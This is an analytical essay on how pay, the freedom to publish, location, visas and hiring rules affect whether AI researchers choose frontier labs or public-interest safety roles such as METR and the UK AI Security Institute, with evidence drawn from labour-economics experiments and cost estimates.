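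Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. The best are so hard to replace that executives have to listen to them, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top staff. If so, researchers who stay have some of their influence because others leave. A threat to resign works only if the company believes it, and Engels and Benton have made such threats more credible. Large holdings of unvested shares make them less credible, because a company can guess that someone with $2 million still to vest will probably not resign over a political donation. Most lab employees are also not stars, and a company can easily ignore a junior engineer's objections.

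Some people stay at a lab so that they can warn the world if something goes badly wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* expresses sympathy for this plan but raises three doubts about it. Labs will probably reserve their most important secrets for senior staff, and restrict access further as the stakes rise. An insider gets only one chance to give a warning. The danger must also be clear enough to justify using that chance. The essay advises software engineers considering a first job at a lab, and its doubts apply less to someone as senior as Hubinger.

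Many people who join labs for the sake of safety think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on building human-level AI. Ishual and Bagiński argue in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that they should say so publicly. Hubinger's statement did this in part, and he did not have to resign to make it. Wanting to speak freely is one of the main reasons to leave a lab, but it applies only to researchers whose contracts, shares or managers would keep them from speaking as freely as he did.

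### Who publishes their reasons

Almost nobody in these accounts says they moved for money, and those who mention it are usually talking about someone else. Coxon says that OpenAI has many more people than Anthropic who are there "just for money" or haven't thought about the stakes. The DeepMind staff who told *Fortune* about cash-heavy offers were explaining why other people had left. Irving openly gives family as his reason and Irpan admits to restlessness, so researchers seem more willing to admit to other personal motives than to financial ones.

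Some researchers who don't mention pay may be giving their reasons honestly. A researcher who would earn about $1 million at either of two labs can truthfully say that she chose one for the colleagues, though she might not say so if the other had offered $200,000.

Employers also affect what people say. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff at his old and new employers before publishing it, though he stresses that he speaks only for himself. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company would let him keep his vested shares only if he promised not to disparage it. He refused to sign and, according to *New York Magazine*, kept the shares in the end. Anyone who did sign would have left no public complaint, and at most a polite departure announcement.

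Wealth affects who can leave. Axios notes that earlier resignations over safety came after years of work, when the researchers' shares had presumably vested. A researcher with several million dollars can take a year off to write about the dangers of AI, while an equally worried colleague with a new mortgage or a visa tied to her job may have to wait.

Researchers who stay for ordinary reasons are the hardest to observe. A researcher who turns down METR because her husband works in London, or because her shares vest next spring, has no reason to write an essay about it. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees, whereas more than 1,000 people signed the letter about pacing AI while working at a lab. These signatories expressed concern about the speed of AI development, and most of them presumably still work for the companies setting that speed, though signing doesn't mean they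 thought they should leave. An anonymous survey could ask them which outside jobs they have considered, and whether pay, family, visas or the work itself made them stay.

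## Experiments on pay, mission and distance in other professions

Unlike published explanations and pay records, an experiment can show what a researcher would have done with a different offer, because it randomly varies the salary or city each person sees. Nobody has run one on AI researchers choosing between labs and safety work. The call-centre experiment on working from home estimated the monetary value of hours and commuting, but not of a mission or the freedom to publish. For those, the closest evidence comes from studies of biologists, Mexican civil servants and African health workers, who all earned far less than a METR engineer does.

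### Biologists with several job offers

The economist Scott Stern's 2004 paper, *Do scientists pay to be scientists?*, compares jobs that let biologists publish their discoveries with jobs that don't. The choice is much like the one between an open research organisation and a secretive lab. The study isn't an experiment, but it gets around the problem that able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions. Stern collected all the final offers each biologist held at the same time, so he could compare jobs offered to the same person, with the same ability.

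Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the sample. Stern surveyed people with biology PhDs who were finishing a first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre. Of these, 66 had more than one offer, and together they held 164. His main result comes from an equation of this form:

ln(s) = c − 0.19 × P + other features of the job

Here s is the salary in one offer, and P is 1 if the employer lets its scientists publish and 0 if it doesn't. c differs for each scientist and covers everything about her that affects all her offers, including her ability. The coefficient of −0.19 means that an offer with permission to publish paid about 17 percent less than an offer without it to the same person (Williams rounds this to 20 percent). When Stern left out c and compared offers across people, the discount disappeared.

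Publishing may be worth more to these biologists than 17 percent of their pay. Companies can also gain from letting staff publish, for instance by keeping in touch with outside science, and a scientist with other offers can bargain for part of that gain. In Stern's model, the pay at a company that allows publishing differs from the pay at one that doesn't by

q × (k × b − z)

where q is the scientist's ability, b is the company's gain from publishing, k is the share of that gain she wins for herself, and z is what publishing is worth to her. Pay is lower at the open company only if z is larger than k × b. The discount that Stern measured is what remains of z after the company has shared some of its gain.

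The discount was similar when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities, so it doesn't just reflect the low pay of professors. Accepted and rejected offers also looked alike, which makes it less likely that companies were making low offers they didn't expect anyone to take. But the sample was small, with 66 people from institutions where publishing matters most.

Williams also points out that the biologists may have wanted papers to get a better job later. If so, the pay cut was partly an investment. The same could be true of a researcher who spends two years publishing at METR and then joins a lab at a higher grade than she could have gotten before.

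Based on Stern's estimate, someone with a $1 million offer from a frontier lab would accept about $830,000 from an employer that let them publish. The middle of METR's usual range is $394,000, so the freedom to publish would make up only a little over a quarter of the difference. Even this assumes that people give up the same percentage of their pay at $1 million as at a biologist's salary, and that the lab forbids publishing altogether, which is often untrue for safety teams.

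Stern's main estimate would also miss most of what an AI researcher gives up, because it compares only baseline salaries. If METR's salaries match the labs', as METR says, the same calculation would show no discount for working there, because the whole sacrifice is in the shares a researcher would get at a lab.

### Scientists who don't mind secrecy

An average discount can hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

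In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the work, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing rules. A scientist who would take $90,000 with permission to publish and $100,000 without it values that permission at $10,000. Stern's method needs people with several real offers, whereas this one works for anybody and gives the whole distribution of these values. Its weakness is that nobody had to accept the job. Some of the scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

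These results suggest that frontier labs can keep their research secret without paying much extra, as long as enough good researchers don't mind secrecy. But Sauermann and Roach note that abler scientists want more pay to give up publishing, so a company that hires only people who don't care about publishing may end up with weaker researchers.

The more able scientists expected higher pay whatever the publishing rules, so even open employers had to pay more for them. For example, an average scientist might want $90,000 with publishing and $95,000 without, while an outstanding one wants $120,000 and $140,000. An open employer could then hire the outstanding scientist for $20,000 less than a secretive one could, but would still pay her $30,000 more than the average scientist. Similarly, a strong researcher would accept less from a safety nonprofit that lets her publish than from a lab, but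 might still want more than the nonprofit can afford.

Scientists who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more extra pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less. Secrecy should therefore put off a researcher who wants to warn the public more than one who wants to build a better model. Benton's move to METR fits this, but the METR researcher who went to OpenAI also wanted to inform the public and chose the more secretive employer.

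Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred a university. They later followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade and related their preferences in graduate school to their first jobs in industry. According to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Sauermann works, high-ability graduates who joined start-ups earned roughly 20 percent less than their peers in established companies.

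Roach and Sauermann recorded preferences before anyone had started work, so the job can't have produced them. Surveys of lab and safety staff can't rule that out. But a start-up can offer shares that may become valuable, so taking a 20 percent pay cut to join one is not the same sacrifice as taking a 20 percent cut to join a nonprofit.

### Two salaries for the same job in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents were to find out what public services people lacked and work with officials to provide them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) used the recruitment drive to test the effects of a higher salary. The three researchers knew of no earlier study that randomised wages to measure how many workers an employer can attract.

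The government advertised in 106 towns, mostly at small community colleges. The salary was set at random, at 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 towns and 3,750 in the other 41. Anyone interested could call a toll-free number, where an operator read from a script and told them the salary for the town where they saw the advertisement. In total, 2,254 applicants then took a three-hour test of intelligence, personality and motivation.

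Dal Bó and colleagues also randomized the job offers. They dropped the 379 applicants with the lowest intelligence scores, sorted the rest by salary and test score, and drew names at random for each vacancy. Each vacancy was in a particular municipality, so some people got an offer near home and others far away.

The table gives the average for the low-salary towns. The second column adds the estimated effect of the higher salary.

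| | 3,750 pesos | 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per town | 18.1 | 22.8 |
| Monthly pay in previous job (pesos) | 3,480 | 4,299 |
| Had work experience | 46% | 63% |
| Intelligence test score (out of 12) | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Took the job when selected | 43% | 58% |

The higher salary attracted people who were more capable by every measure in the table. It doubled the number of applicants per town who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos, above either salary on offer. Those applicants were also more conscientious and emotionally stable on average, though they did no better on a test of integrity.

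The higher salary raised acceptance mostly by keeping the government from losing touch with people. Three to four weeks passed between the test and the offer, and by then the government could not reach about a third of those selected. The higher salary cut this share by 13.5 percentage points but reduced outright refusals by only 1.7 points. Some of the missing people had probably found other work and stopped answering. METR's coding screens, take-home tests and office trial also take time, and a candidate with a lab offer can stop answering before the process ends.

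Dal Bó and colleagues combine the two stages into one number, the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage rise in hires divided by the percentage rise in pay. Applications rose by 26.3 percent and the share taking the job by 35.2 percent, so the number of hires the government could make rose by

1.263 × 1.352 − 1 ≈ 0.71

or 71 percent. Dividing by the 33 percent rise in pay gives an elasticity of about 2.15. The estimate is shaky, because the rise in applications was not statistically significant. The two stages can also work against each other. A higher salary attracts people with better alternatives, and they are more likely to turn the job down in the end.

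Applying this elasticity to METR or a government institute would be a mistake. Only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. Applicants' previous pay averaged 4,276 pesos, so raising the offer from 3,750 to 5,000 moved it from below a typical applicant's previous pay to above it. Raising the top ordinary US federal salary by a third, from $195,200 to about $260,000, would leave it below the bottom of METR's range. Raising METR's pay by a third would bring the middle of its range to about $525,000, still little more than half of the lab's $1 million. The Mexican result suggests that a raise has the largest effect when it lifts an offer above people's alternatives. Neither of these raises would do that for someone with a lab offer, though the federal one could for a postdoc.

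### Higher pay for distant and dangerous places

Because municipalities were assigned at random, this is a rare test of whether higher pay can make up for a bad location. About 80 percent of applicants offered a job less than 100 kilometres from home accepted at either salary. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25 percent at the lower salary but stayed at around 80 percent at the higher one.

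The pattern was similar for poor local conditions. At the lower salary, moving a job from the most to the least developed municipality cut acceptance by about 50 percentage points, and the higher salary was enough to offset this. Drug violence also reduced acceptance at the lower salary, but that effect disappeared when Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for distance and development.

These figures cover only the 238 people whom the government managed to reach, since the others never heard where their job would be. People who stay in touch probably want the job more than those who don't. When Dal Bó and colleagues included nearly everyone selected, each extra ten kilometres reduced the acceptance rate by 1.7 percentage points at the lower salary and 0.7 points at the higher one, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Distance clearly puts people off, but the evidence that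 a third more pay cancels this effect is weaker.

The tax studies found that pay hardly affects whether top inventors stay in their home countries. This is compatible with the Mexican finding, because most of the Mexican applicants were young and out of work and had little to leave behind except their families. An AI researcher in San Francisco may have a well-paid partner and a child at school. For the couple described earlier, moving to Washington would cost $120,000 a year after tax until the partner found work there. Raising the federal salary by a third would add only $65,000 before tax.

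A new graduate without those ties is more like the Mexican applicants. Higher pay might be quite effective at attracting her to posts in Gaithersburg or Brussels. An agency could easily test this by advertising the same post at different salaries in cities chosen at random.

### Does high pay attract less committed people?

Charities and governments often worry that if they pay more, they will get people who come for the money. Dal Bó and colleagues use a simple model to show when that should happen. Leaving aside the effort of applying and any later change in circumstances, a person applies if

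w + p ≥ v

where w is the advertised salary, v is what she can earn elsewhere, and p is what serving the public is worth to her in money.

If two researchers could each earn $600,000 elsewhere, and one values the mission at $250,000 a year and the other at $50,000, only the first would apply for a job paying $400,000. At $560,000 both would apply, which lowers the average commitment of the applicants. But the more committed researcher would still be among them, and the employer could turn the other down.

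Higher pay can also raise the average commitment of those who join. Suppose one researcher could earn $300,000 elsewhere and values the mission at $50,000, while another could earn $700,000 and values it at $200,000. A salary of $400,000 attracts only the first, and $500,000 attracts both. The lower salary keeps out the more committed researcher because she has the better outside offer. This happens when people who value the mission more also have better outside offers, and the difference in their outside pay is larger than the difference in how much they value the mission.

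In Mexico, applicants in the high-salary towns scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what people fear, which is that higher pay attracts less motivated applicants. Finan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) that "there is no trade-off."

The evidence is mixed, because the higher salary raised applicants' motivation scores on the questionnaire but reduced the share who said they had done charity work in the past year. That share was 61 percent in the low-salary towns and almost 10 percentage points lower in the high-salary ones. The statistical evidence for this fall is at least as strong as that for the rise in the motivation score. Applicants in the high-salary towns were more likely to have worked, so they may have had less time for charity. They also had more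 reason to make a good impression on the questionnaire, which they filled in while applying, though Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of exaggeration and found none. The motivation score also didn't predict which selected applicants would take the job, so on this evidence it is hard to tell self-interested applicants from devoted ones.

J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* adds that the study did not examine job performance. A study of health workers in Zambia did examine it.

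### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment run with the Zambian government as it recruited nationwide for a new health care position. Bandiera told the American Economic Association that an official had asked whether putting the new workers on the ministry's career ladder would bring in "people with less sense of community". The experiment covered 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*. The advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others.

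Once hired, everyone had the same career prospects, whichever advertisement they had seen, so any later difference in performance must come from selection.

The career advertisements did attract less public-spirited applicants on average, but this was true only among the less talented. The extra applicants at the top were more talented and just as public-spirited, and they were the ones hired. An earlier version of the study, by Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016), reports that workers recruited through the career advertisements made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children in their areas fell by 5 percentage points, which the later version describes as a 25 percent decrease in child malnutrition.

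The experiment is strong evidence that an employer can attract ambitious people without harming its mission, because it measured children's health rather than questionnaire answers. It is weaker evidence about high pay, because it varied the emphasis on a career rather than the salary. The result also depended on the employer being able to choose the best from a large pool of applicants. METR says it has too few strong applicants, so it is less able to turn down capable people who don't care much about its mission.

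### Expected earnings in Uganda

In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied how much people in Uganda expected to earn from a new job as a village health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But people also took the higher earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those with the strongest wish to help others were less likely to apply. These people tended to stay in the job longest and perform best.

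In the model above, a higher salary can attract less committed applicants but can't drive away committed ones. Deserranno's result also requires that w changes p. If a high salary makes the job look less useful, the mission becomes worth less to the people who valued it most, and some of them don't apply.

This helps explain why the three studies differ. The Ugandan job was new and villagers knew little about it, so the earnings were one of their few clues to its purpose. In Mexico the advertisement described the job first, and callers heard the salary only after an operator had taken their details. The Zambian job was also new, but applicants may take a path to promotion in the health service as a sign that the work is important, and high earnings as a sign that it is mainly a way to make money. The Zambian employer also hired from the top of its pool, where talent and public spirit did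 not conflict. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them by running the three designs in one country.

An AI researcher can read METR's reports and talk to its staff, so its salaries should add little to what she knows about its purpose. A new nonprofit with no published work is closer to the Ugandan case. If it offered salaries of $500,000 from the start, some of the people it most wanted to hire might suspect that it was really a for-profit company.

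Whether a salary is high enough to attract people for the money depends on what else they could earn. A researcher with a lab offer of $1 million gives up $295,000 a year after tax to work at METR, so she probably cares about something other than pay. A postdoc on $50,000 would earn several times as much in the same job, so her acceptance is almost no evidence of her commitment. An employer worried about motivation therefore has more reason to test it in applicants from universities than in those from labs.

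The same reasoning applies to safety teams inside the labs. They can offer interesting safety work at a lab's full pay, so even someone with p close to zero may apply. Coxon's remark that many people at OpenAI are there "just for money" would fit this, though he was describing colleagues he had chosen to leave. Like the Zambian government, frontier labs can choose from many applicants, but commitment to safety is harder to check than the number of households a health worker visits.

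### Extra pay for work that people consider immoral

A mission can lead people to accept less pay, but some researchers regard work at a frontier lab as wrong, and a lab would have to pay them more. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys of which work people see as immoral with official pay records and found that work seen as immoral pays more.

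Pay records alone can't show that jobs pay more because they are seen as immoral, since those jobs may also be risky or require rare skills. Schneider and colleagues set up a small labour market in a laboratory, where they could change whether the work was immoral and keep everything else the same. Immoral work paid more there too, and the people who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to do it. Outside the laboratory, those people also had a relative preference for jobs that others consider immoral.

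This sorting limits how much extra an employer has to pay. If 600 of 1,000 qualified researchers have no objection to working at a lab and the other 400 would want at least $200,000 a year extra, labs with 500 posts can fill them all without paying a premium. To fill 700 posts, they would also have to hire 100 of the researchers who object, at a premium of at least $200,000 each. If they paid everyone in the same job alike, the premium would cost at least $140 million a year, and most of it would go to people who never objected. Rapid growth could therefore make researchers' moral objections expensive for the labs, even if nobody's opinion changed.

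Nobody knows how close the labs are to that point. Competition for rare talent would raise pay even if every researcher approved of the work, so the labs' high pay isn't evidence that they have reached it. The laboratory result also concerns small sums and acts that most participants could agree were wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about the AI labs. Carlsmith left a charitable funder for Anthropic because he wanted to shape Claude's character. A researcher who shares Bengio's view might refuse the same post at any salary, so an average of the pay each would require wouldn't describe either of them.

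## Measures meant to change the choice

Employers have tried most of the obvious ways to draw AI researchers into public-interest roles. None compared people who got better terms with similar people who didn't, as the Mexican government did in its hiring experiment. The evidence is therefore mainly a record of what a few employers offered and whom they hired.

### Raising nonprofit pay

A nonprofit can lose good candidates over low pay even when no AI lab is bidding for them. AIM, an incubator that trains people to found charities, used to pay all its staff between about £42,000 and £55,000. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it says it lost its preferred candidate at least three times within 18 months over a gap of about £5,000 a year. In a staff survey that April, 47 percent said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 35 percent were at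 least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary stayed the same.

AIM then let staff name their own salaries, within a London range of £40,000 to £90,000. Each person fills in a budget that AIM never sees and requests a single figure, which AIM doesn't negotiate. Requests were well below the maximum, which outsiders had predicted everyone would ask for. The average salary rose by about £10,000, which costs AIM a little more than £200,000 a year for just over 20 staff.

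It is too early to know whether AIM now loses fewer candidates. The restraint in pay requests may not last, because people with expensive lives could hardly afford to join under the old policy, and AIM expects future recruits to ask for more. The gap between METR's pay and a frontier lab's is about 90 times the £5,000 over which AIM lost candidates. AIM's experience is most relevant to managers and operations staff at safety organisations, whose other offers come from charities and ordinary companies.

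METR has raised its pay by much more. An early METR advert, apparently from late 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000. Its lowest advertised salary for researchers is now above that maximum, and the midpoint of the range has risen by 82 percent, from $217,000 to about $394,000. A rise of that size costs about $6 million a year for a staff of 35, and METR still can't hire as many people as it wants.

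METR's early advert allowed hybrid or remote work, but it now advertises research jobs on site in Berkeley. By Cullen and colleagues' estimate, a salary of $394,000 on site is worth about the same as $293,000 with some work from home, so the offer improved by only about a third.

Critics of high nonprofit pay on the Effective Altruism Forum worry that it attracts less committed people. Some also argue that lower salaries would let the same donations fund more jobs, and that many capable people in the movement can't find one. This is a good argument if money limits the number of jobs, but METR's founder says that money isn't the limit at METR.

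Others point out that donors give more readily when they know the staff live frugally. One reply is that these donors may be misjudging what they pay for. Suppose a charity spends $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and its two founders together take $80,000 to $140,000 less than they could earn elsewhere. The low salaries cut its costs by about a quarter, so it looks like better value than a charity that does the same work but pays its founders normally. Some contributors want evaluators to count the forgone pay as a donation from the founders, which would remove the reason to underpay. This would change less in AI safety, where nobody can calculate a cost per life saved.

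### Exemptions from government pay and hiring rules

When the AI Security Institute opened in November 2023, it advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. It can pay this much because its technical jobs are outside the civil service's pay framework for digital staff. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026 lists a base salary of £61,620 for a mid-grade researcher, plus an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380.

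The exemption has not kept pay rising. The top package was £145,000 in 2025, when AISI advertised the post of *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, and it was the same in 2026. AISI raised the base salary at that grade by £5,835 but cut the allowance by the same amount. A recruit at the top gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions, which depend on base salary.

The allowances are cheap for a government. Paying the largest allowance to all of AISI's roughly 100 employees would cost about £7 million a year, or around an eighth of the institute's budget.

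Hiring rules were a separate obstacle. The British civil service must normally hire by open competition, which is slow, while AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, provided it gave them several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the regulator later raised the number and gave other organisations the same option. This costs almost no money, but it gives up some of open competition's protection against favouritism. Speed may matter a lot, since the Mexican government lost touch with many of its chosen candidates while they waited.

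AISI has hired well by most accounts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of its staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. But neither source gives a count of these hires, and nobody knows how many people turned down jobs at AISI.

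The higher salaries probably don't account for much of this success. £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly what the ordinary US federal scales allowed in 2025, so CAISI could have offered as much without any exemption. The comparison is rough because private salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, so £145,000 is a better offer in London. But AISI also had about eight times CAISI's budget, quick hiring and early access to new models, and any of these could have mattered more than the allowance.

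Managers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) still consider pay and retention a problem. In mid-2026 they advertised for someone to work on both, including the technical allowance. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, calls these top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer. It offers £44,620, less than a third of what the institute's best-paid researchers earn.

### Fixed terms with a way back to industry

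A researcher may be willing to spend two years in government but fear that she couldn't return to a company afterwards. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, tries to remove that fear. It initially aimed to place about 1,000 early-career engineers in federal agencies for two years. Fortune (2025) reports that salaries are $150,000 to $200,000 and that more than two dozen partner companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to consider the engineers for jobs when their terms end. OPM, the federal personnel office, also promises the engineers a recruiting fair with these companies. Some experienced managers join on leave from their employers.

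By November 2026 Tech Force had about 500 engineers, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who runs OPM, said the programme was going really well, and its numbers compare well with those of earlier schemes. The previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

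The administration had also just pushed hundreds of thousands of employees to leave and dismantled many of its technology units, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). Some of the 500 are presumably filling those gaps. The 500 salaries total between $75 million and $100 million a year, at least seven times CAISI's whole budget.

Tech Force is only weak evidence that a way back to industry attracts AI researchers. It combined the fixed term with good pay for young engineers and the backing of famous companies, so nobody can say which of these attracted the recruits. Few recruits can have been choosing between an agency and a frontier lab's safety team.

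AISI uses fixed terms too. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists a research engineer and other AISI staff on 24-month temporary appointments, and some employees call their time there a "tour of duty". In an advert for a *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI asks for at least 24 months and four days a week.

Short terms make it easier to join, but they also make people more likely to leave. If everyone at a 100-person institute left after two years, it would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Higher pay might not keep them. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded from interviews that pay reform alone would do little to reduce turnover in the civil service. It expected more from changing promotion incentives and from ministers and top officials trying to keep people in post.

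### Other cities, remote work and visas

Offices outside the main hub are meant for researchers who would take the job but won't move. AISI offers desks in six other British cities, but its cyber security researchers must spend part of each week in London, which rules out living in Edinburgh for most people. No one has published figures on how many recruits any of these offices brought in.

Visa sponsorship removes a legal barrier that higher pay cannot. AISI says it can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some jobs also require security clearance, as the 2025 post in strategic awareness did. The two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco on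 a 24-month appointment could therefore become eligible only as her contract ends.

Governments could also make visas easier for AI researchers to get. The United States has recently moved in the opposite direction, repeatedly trying to impose a fee of about $100,000 on new H-1B visas.

### Computing power and unreleased models

Some researchers stay at labs because they can't do their work elsewhere. AISI addresses this by offering technical staff plenty of computing power and access to several frontier models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that got to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New York Times.

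The government pays nothing for AISI's access to the companies' models, but the access depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI has no legal power to make them share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the arrangement has been under threat. If a lab withdrew, AISI would lose one of the best reasons for researchers to work there, and higher pay could not restore the access. AISI's researchers also get no information about how the companies train their models, which someone on a lab's safety team might have.

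Switzerland has tried to give researchers a public model. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, an opinion essay, praises Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. They published its data and development process along with the model. Apertus might well persuade researchers who want to study how training data shape a model to stay at a university. It does not meet the needs of those who want to study the most dangerous models, because its makers did not design it to compete with the frontier labs. The essay offers no evidence that anyone turned down a lab to work on Apertus.

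### Shares, conflicts of interest and the right to criticise

Governments often make officials sell shares that could bias them, which can be expensive for someone from an AI company. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would have been worth somewhat less than $22.5 million at the second, because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Hogarth told a newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling was "expensive" but right.

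Tech Force lets recruits keep their shares, but they may lose any that haven't vested unless their company lets vesting continue while they are away.

The drawback is the conflict of interest. It may be tolerable for an engineer who rebuilds a benefits website, but an examiner with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose money if she found Anthropic's next model unsafe. An institute that evaluates the labs can hardly copy this measure. It could ask recruits to put their money in a fund someone else manages, but that would not help while a lock-up or a private company's rules prevent them from selling.

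Labs can also change their own employment terms. After the non-disparagement agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreement. The change cost OpenAI no cash and made it safer for people to explain why they left. It did not affect unvested shares, which are the larger financial reason to stay.

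### Proposals without a record

Several American proposals would loosen pay and hiring rules for the government's AI experts. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, puts the top of federal pay scales at about $250,000, above the ordinary ceiling, and calls this a fraction of what even an average AI specialist can earn. The institute wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time Tech Force Reserve. Part-time service could suit a lab researcher who won't resign, but it would worsen the conflict of interest.

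According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, a House bill would let the government's AI center hire up to 15 technical experts at executive pay rates, and a Senate bill would raise the number of specialists NIST may hire under an existing authority from 15 to 30. Another House bill would give people on fixed terms, such as Tech Force engineers, a faster route to permanent federal jobs. The bill's sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*. All three bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

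Higher pay limits would do little for CAISI on its current budget of $10 million. Fifteen experts at $250,000 each would cost $3.75 million, leaving less for other staff and computing power. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring legislation to make the center permanent, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

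All these measures aim to make more researchers willing to take public-interest roles, but that produces more safety research only if organisations can put those researchers to work. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS Research interviewed described a shortage of senior supervisors, even where organisations had money. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little guidance, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate.

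A simple model shows why this matters. Let A be the number of capable newcomers willing to join in a year, S the number of senior researchers, and k the number of newcomers each can supervise. Then

newcomers who start = the smaller of A and k × S

A field with 50 senior researchers who can each take on two newcomers has room for 100. If higher pay doubles the number of willing newcomers from 300 to 600, still only 100 can start. Ten more senior researchers would make room for another 20 and also do research of their own.

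The interviews summarise impressions and don't give a value for k. Still, MATS exists to train newcomers, so it has no obvious interest in reporting that employers can't absorb them. Job adverts also suggest that employers have little room for newcomers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on one day in June 2026. Four of them, about 6 percent, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. Some of those titles, such as chief of staff, have nothing to do with supervising research. The share of early-career jobs was nearly the same at Anthropic, so safety organisations may resemble the rest of the industry.

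Several remedies that interviewees suggested would help employers choose people more than train them. A four-week work trial, for example, could screen four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship, and a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor would make references easier to compare. Both would reduce the risk of a bad hire, but good hires would still need someone to learn from. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't grow because of internal headcount limits, which their managers could lift with little downside.

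Fixed terms make the shortage worse, because a recruit on a two-year term may spend much of the first year learning and then leave around the time she could start teaching others.

The organisations MATS spoke to expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior staff to carry out experiments, as AI agents take over that work. They would need even more people with the judgement to direct the agents, whom the labs pay most to keep.

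### What it would cost to attract 100 senior researchers

Senior researchers are therefore the natural target for extra money. The middle of METR's range is $394,000 a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million for an ordinary lab researcher. Closing half of that gap would mean paying each researcher $303,000 more, or $697,000 a year. For 100 researchers, the raises would cost $30.3 million a year, on top of the $39.4 million they would earn at METR's usual rate.

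The raises alone would cost three times CAISI's budget, more than twice what METR would spend on salaries if all 35 of its staff earned $394,000, and nearly two-fifths of AISI's yearly budget. If pay started instead at the top of the ordinary US federal scales, closing half the gap for 100 people would cost $40.2 million.

For the hypothetical researcher in the Bay Area, a raise of this size reduces what METR's other features must be worth from $295,000 a year to about $144,000 after tax. It changes the decision only for people who value those features at an amount between these two figures. Someone who values them at $350,000 would have come anyway, and someone who values them at $50,000 will still choose the lab. No survey has measured how many researchers fall in that range.

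Let s be the yearly raise and f the share of recruits who would have come without it. The cost of the raises for each additional researcher is

s / (1 − f)

| Share who would have come anyway | Additional researchers | Yearly cost of raises per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $303,000 |
| 50% | 50 | $606,000 |
| 80% | 20 | $1.5 million |
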